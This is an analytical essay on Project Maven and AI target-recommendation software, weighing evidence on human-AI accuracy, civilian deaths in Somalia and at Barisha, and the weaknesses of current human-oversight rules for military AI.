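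How well people and AI perform together depends heavily on which is more accurate alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

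As classifiers improve, someone will use figures like these to argue for removing the reviewer. That argument is much weaker in targeting than in tasks where every mistake does equal harm. An error total counts an escaped launcher and a bombed clinic as one mistake each, even though the reviewer is there to prevent mistakes like the bombed clinic. The results also varied widely between experiments, and they do not come from target review.

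How people and software combine their answers also matters. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary advice-taking with a scheme in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. If their mistakes are unrelated, the scheme is right with probability:

(person right × AI right) + (person right × AI wrong × second person right) + (person wrong × AI right × second person right)

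If people are right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, this comes to 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or about 93 per cent, which is better than the AI alone. If people are right only 70 per cent of the time, it comes to about 87 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone. So the judge-first screen with a second analyst beats the AI only if the analysts are accurate enough, and an armed force can find out whether they are only by testing them without the software.

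*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) treats the person and the automated part of a weapon system as two detectors, each with its own sensitivity and cut-off for calling something a target. A test result therefore holds only for the settings used in the test. If a commander lowers the software's cut-off to get more targets, the reviewers face a different mix of cases, and testers need to measure the catch rate again.

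### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

The most important outcome is whether fewer civilians die. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept, compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's arrival. According to Manson's book, Maven reached the Baledogle airbase in December 2017, and the analysis uses that date. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the article and gives the figures.

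| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the higher number of deaths per strike. So few strikes harmed civilians that chance could explain the rise in their share of all strikes from one in seven to one in five.

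Maven may still have caused some of the extra strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets. But in March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules covered only the last nine of the 24 months before Maven but all of the later period, which would make the figures for the two periods differ even if Maven had no effect. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

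Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Analysts in the early Somalia deployment soon gave up on the flickering software, so Maven may have had very little influence on strikes for part of the later period. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The analysis does not show that Maven increased civilian deaths.

The rise in deaths per strike in Somalia is a fair answer to claims of greater precision. Asked about the findings, a Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". If the software had made strikes much safer, deaths per strike should have fallen unless the looser rules outweighed the benefit. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published figures that separate the two effects.

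Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that the three had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

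A test of the model's accuracy would count Barisha as a success, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was treating the people inside as fighters. Only a test that scored the whole recommendation, including who was in the vehicle, would have recorded that error.

Better outcome studies would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. The military's records may not allow this. Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the civilian whose death the Pentagon acknowledged after the February 2024 strikes. Central Command first told Airwars that there was no indication AI had been involved in the targeting, then that it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology chief had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that they do not cover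 the technology used to choose targets.

This information is getting scarcer. The US military's Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also scrapped a records database. In Iran, Maven supported almost all of the about 13,500 American strikes, so there are hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

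### What the rules require of an interface

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status, and that give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, not software that only recommends targets. They say this exclusion rests on the flawed presumption that such software preserves human judgement.

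One proposal would update the directive to require one named, accountable person for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and logs that auditors can read. The logs would solve the problem Central Command had over al-Rawi's death. The review requirement is weaker, because a unit could report full compliance while catching hardly any errors.

According to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would have the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to attack. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December 2026 that lawmakers were still weighing other additions to the annual defence bill, so the provision could change or be dropped.

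The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. Under it, states should test systems rigorously throughout their life and train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can reduce the risk of automation bias. It sets no standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch.

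Draft text in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons has also included measures against automation bias among operators. States met in November 2026 to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, the working definition covers only single systems that both select and strike targets, which would exclude Maven. The draft's measures would then apply to people who supervise such weapons but not to those who approve Maven's recommendations.

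Civilian regulators face the same choice between rules that are easy to check and rules that work. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires human oversight of high-risk AI and mentions automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of enforcing this requirement. An inspector can use a checklist, for instance to confirm that overseers have heard about automation bias and have a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and count the errors they catch. Observation costs far more and may need repeating after each software update, so the paper suggests using it where a checklist gives no clear answer. The expense is easier to justify for software that helps choose whom to kill than for most systems the Act covers.

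Hudson wants a stronger rule that would suspend a system from similar missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending systems when doubts arise about their reliability. But a suspension triggered by deaths comes late, and it cannot work if the military does not know which software a strike relied on. Planted-error tests could trigger a suspension earlier. If the rule required a catch rate of at least 50 per cent, a team that caught 56 of 93 planted errors (60 per cent) would only just pass, because its true rate could be as low as 50 per cent.
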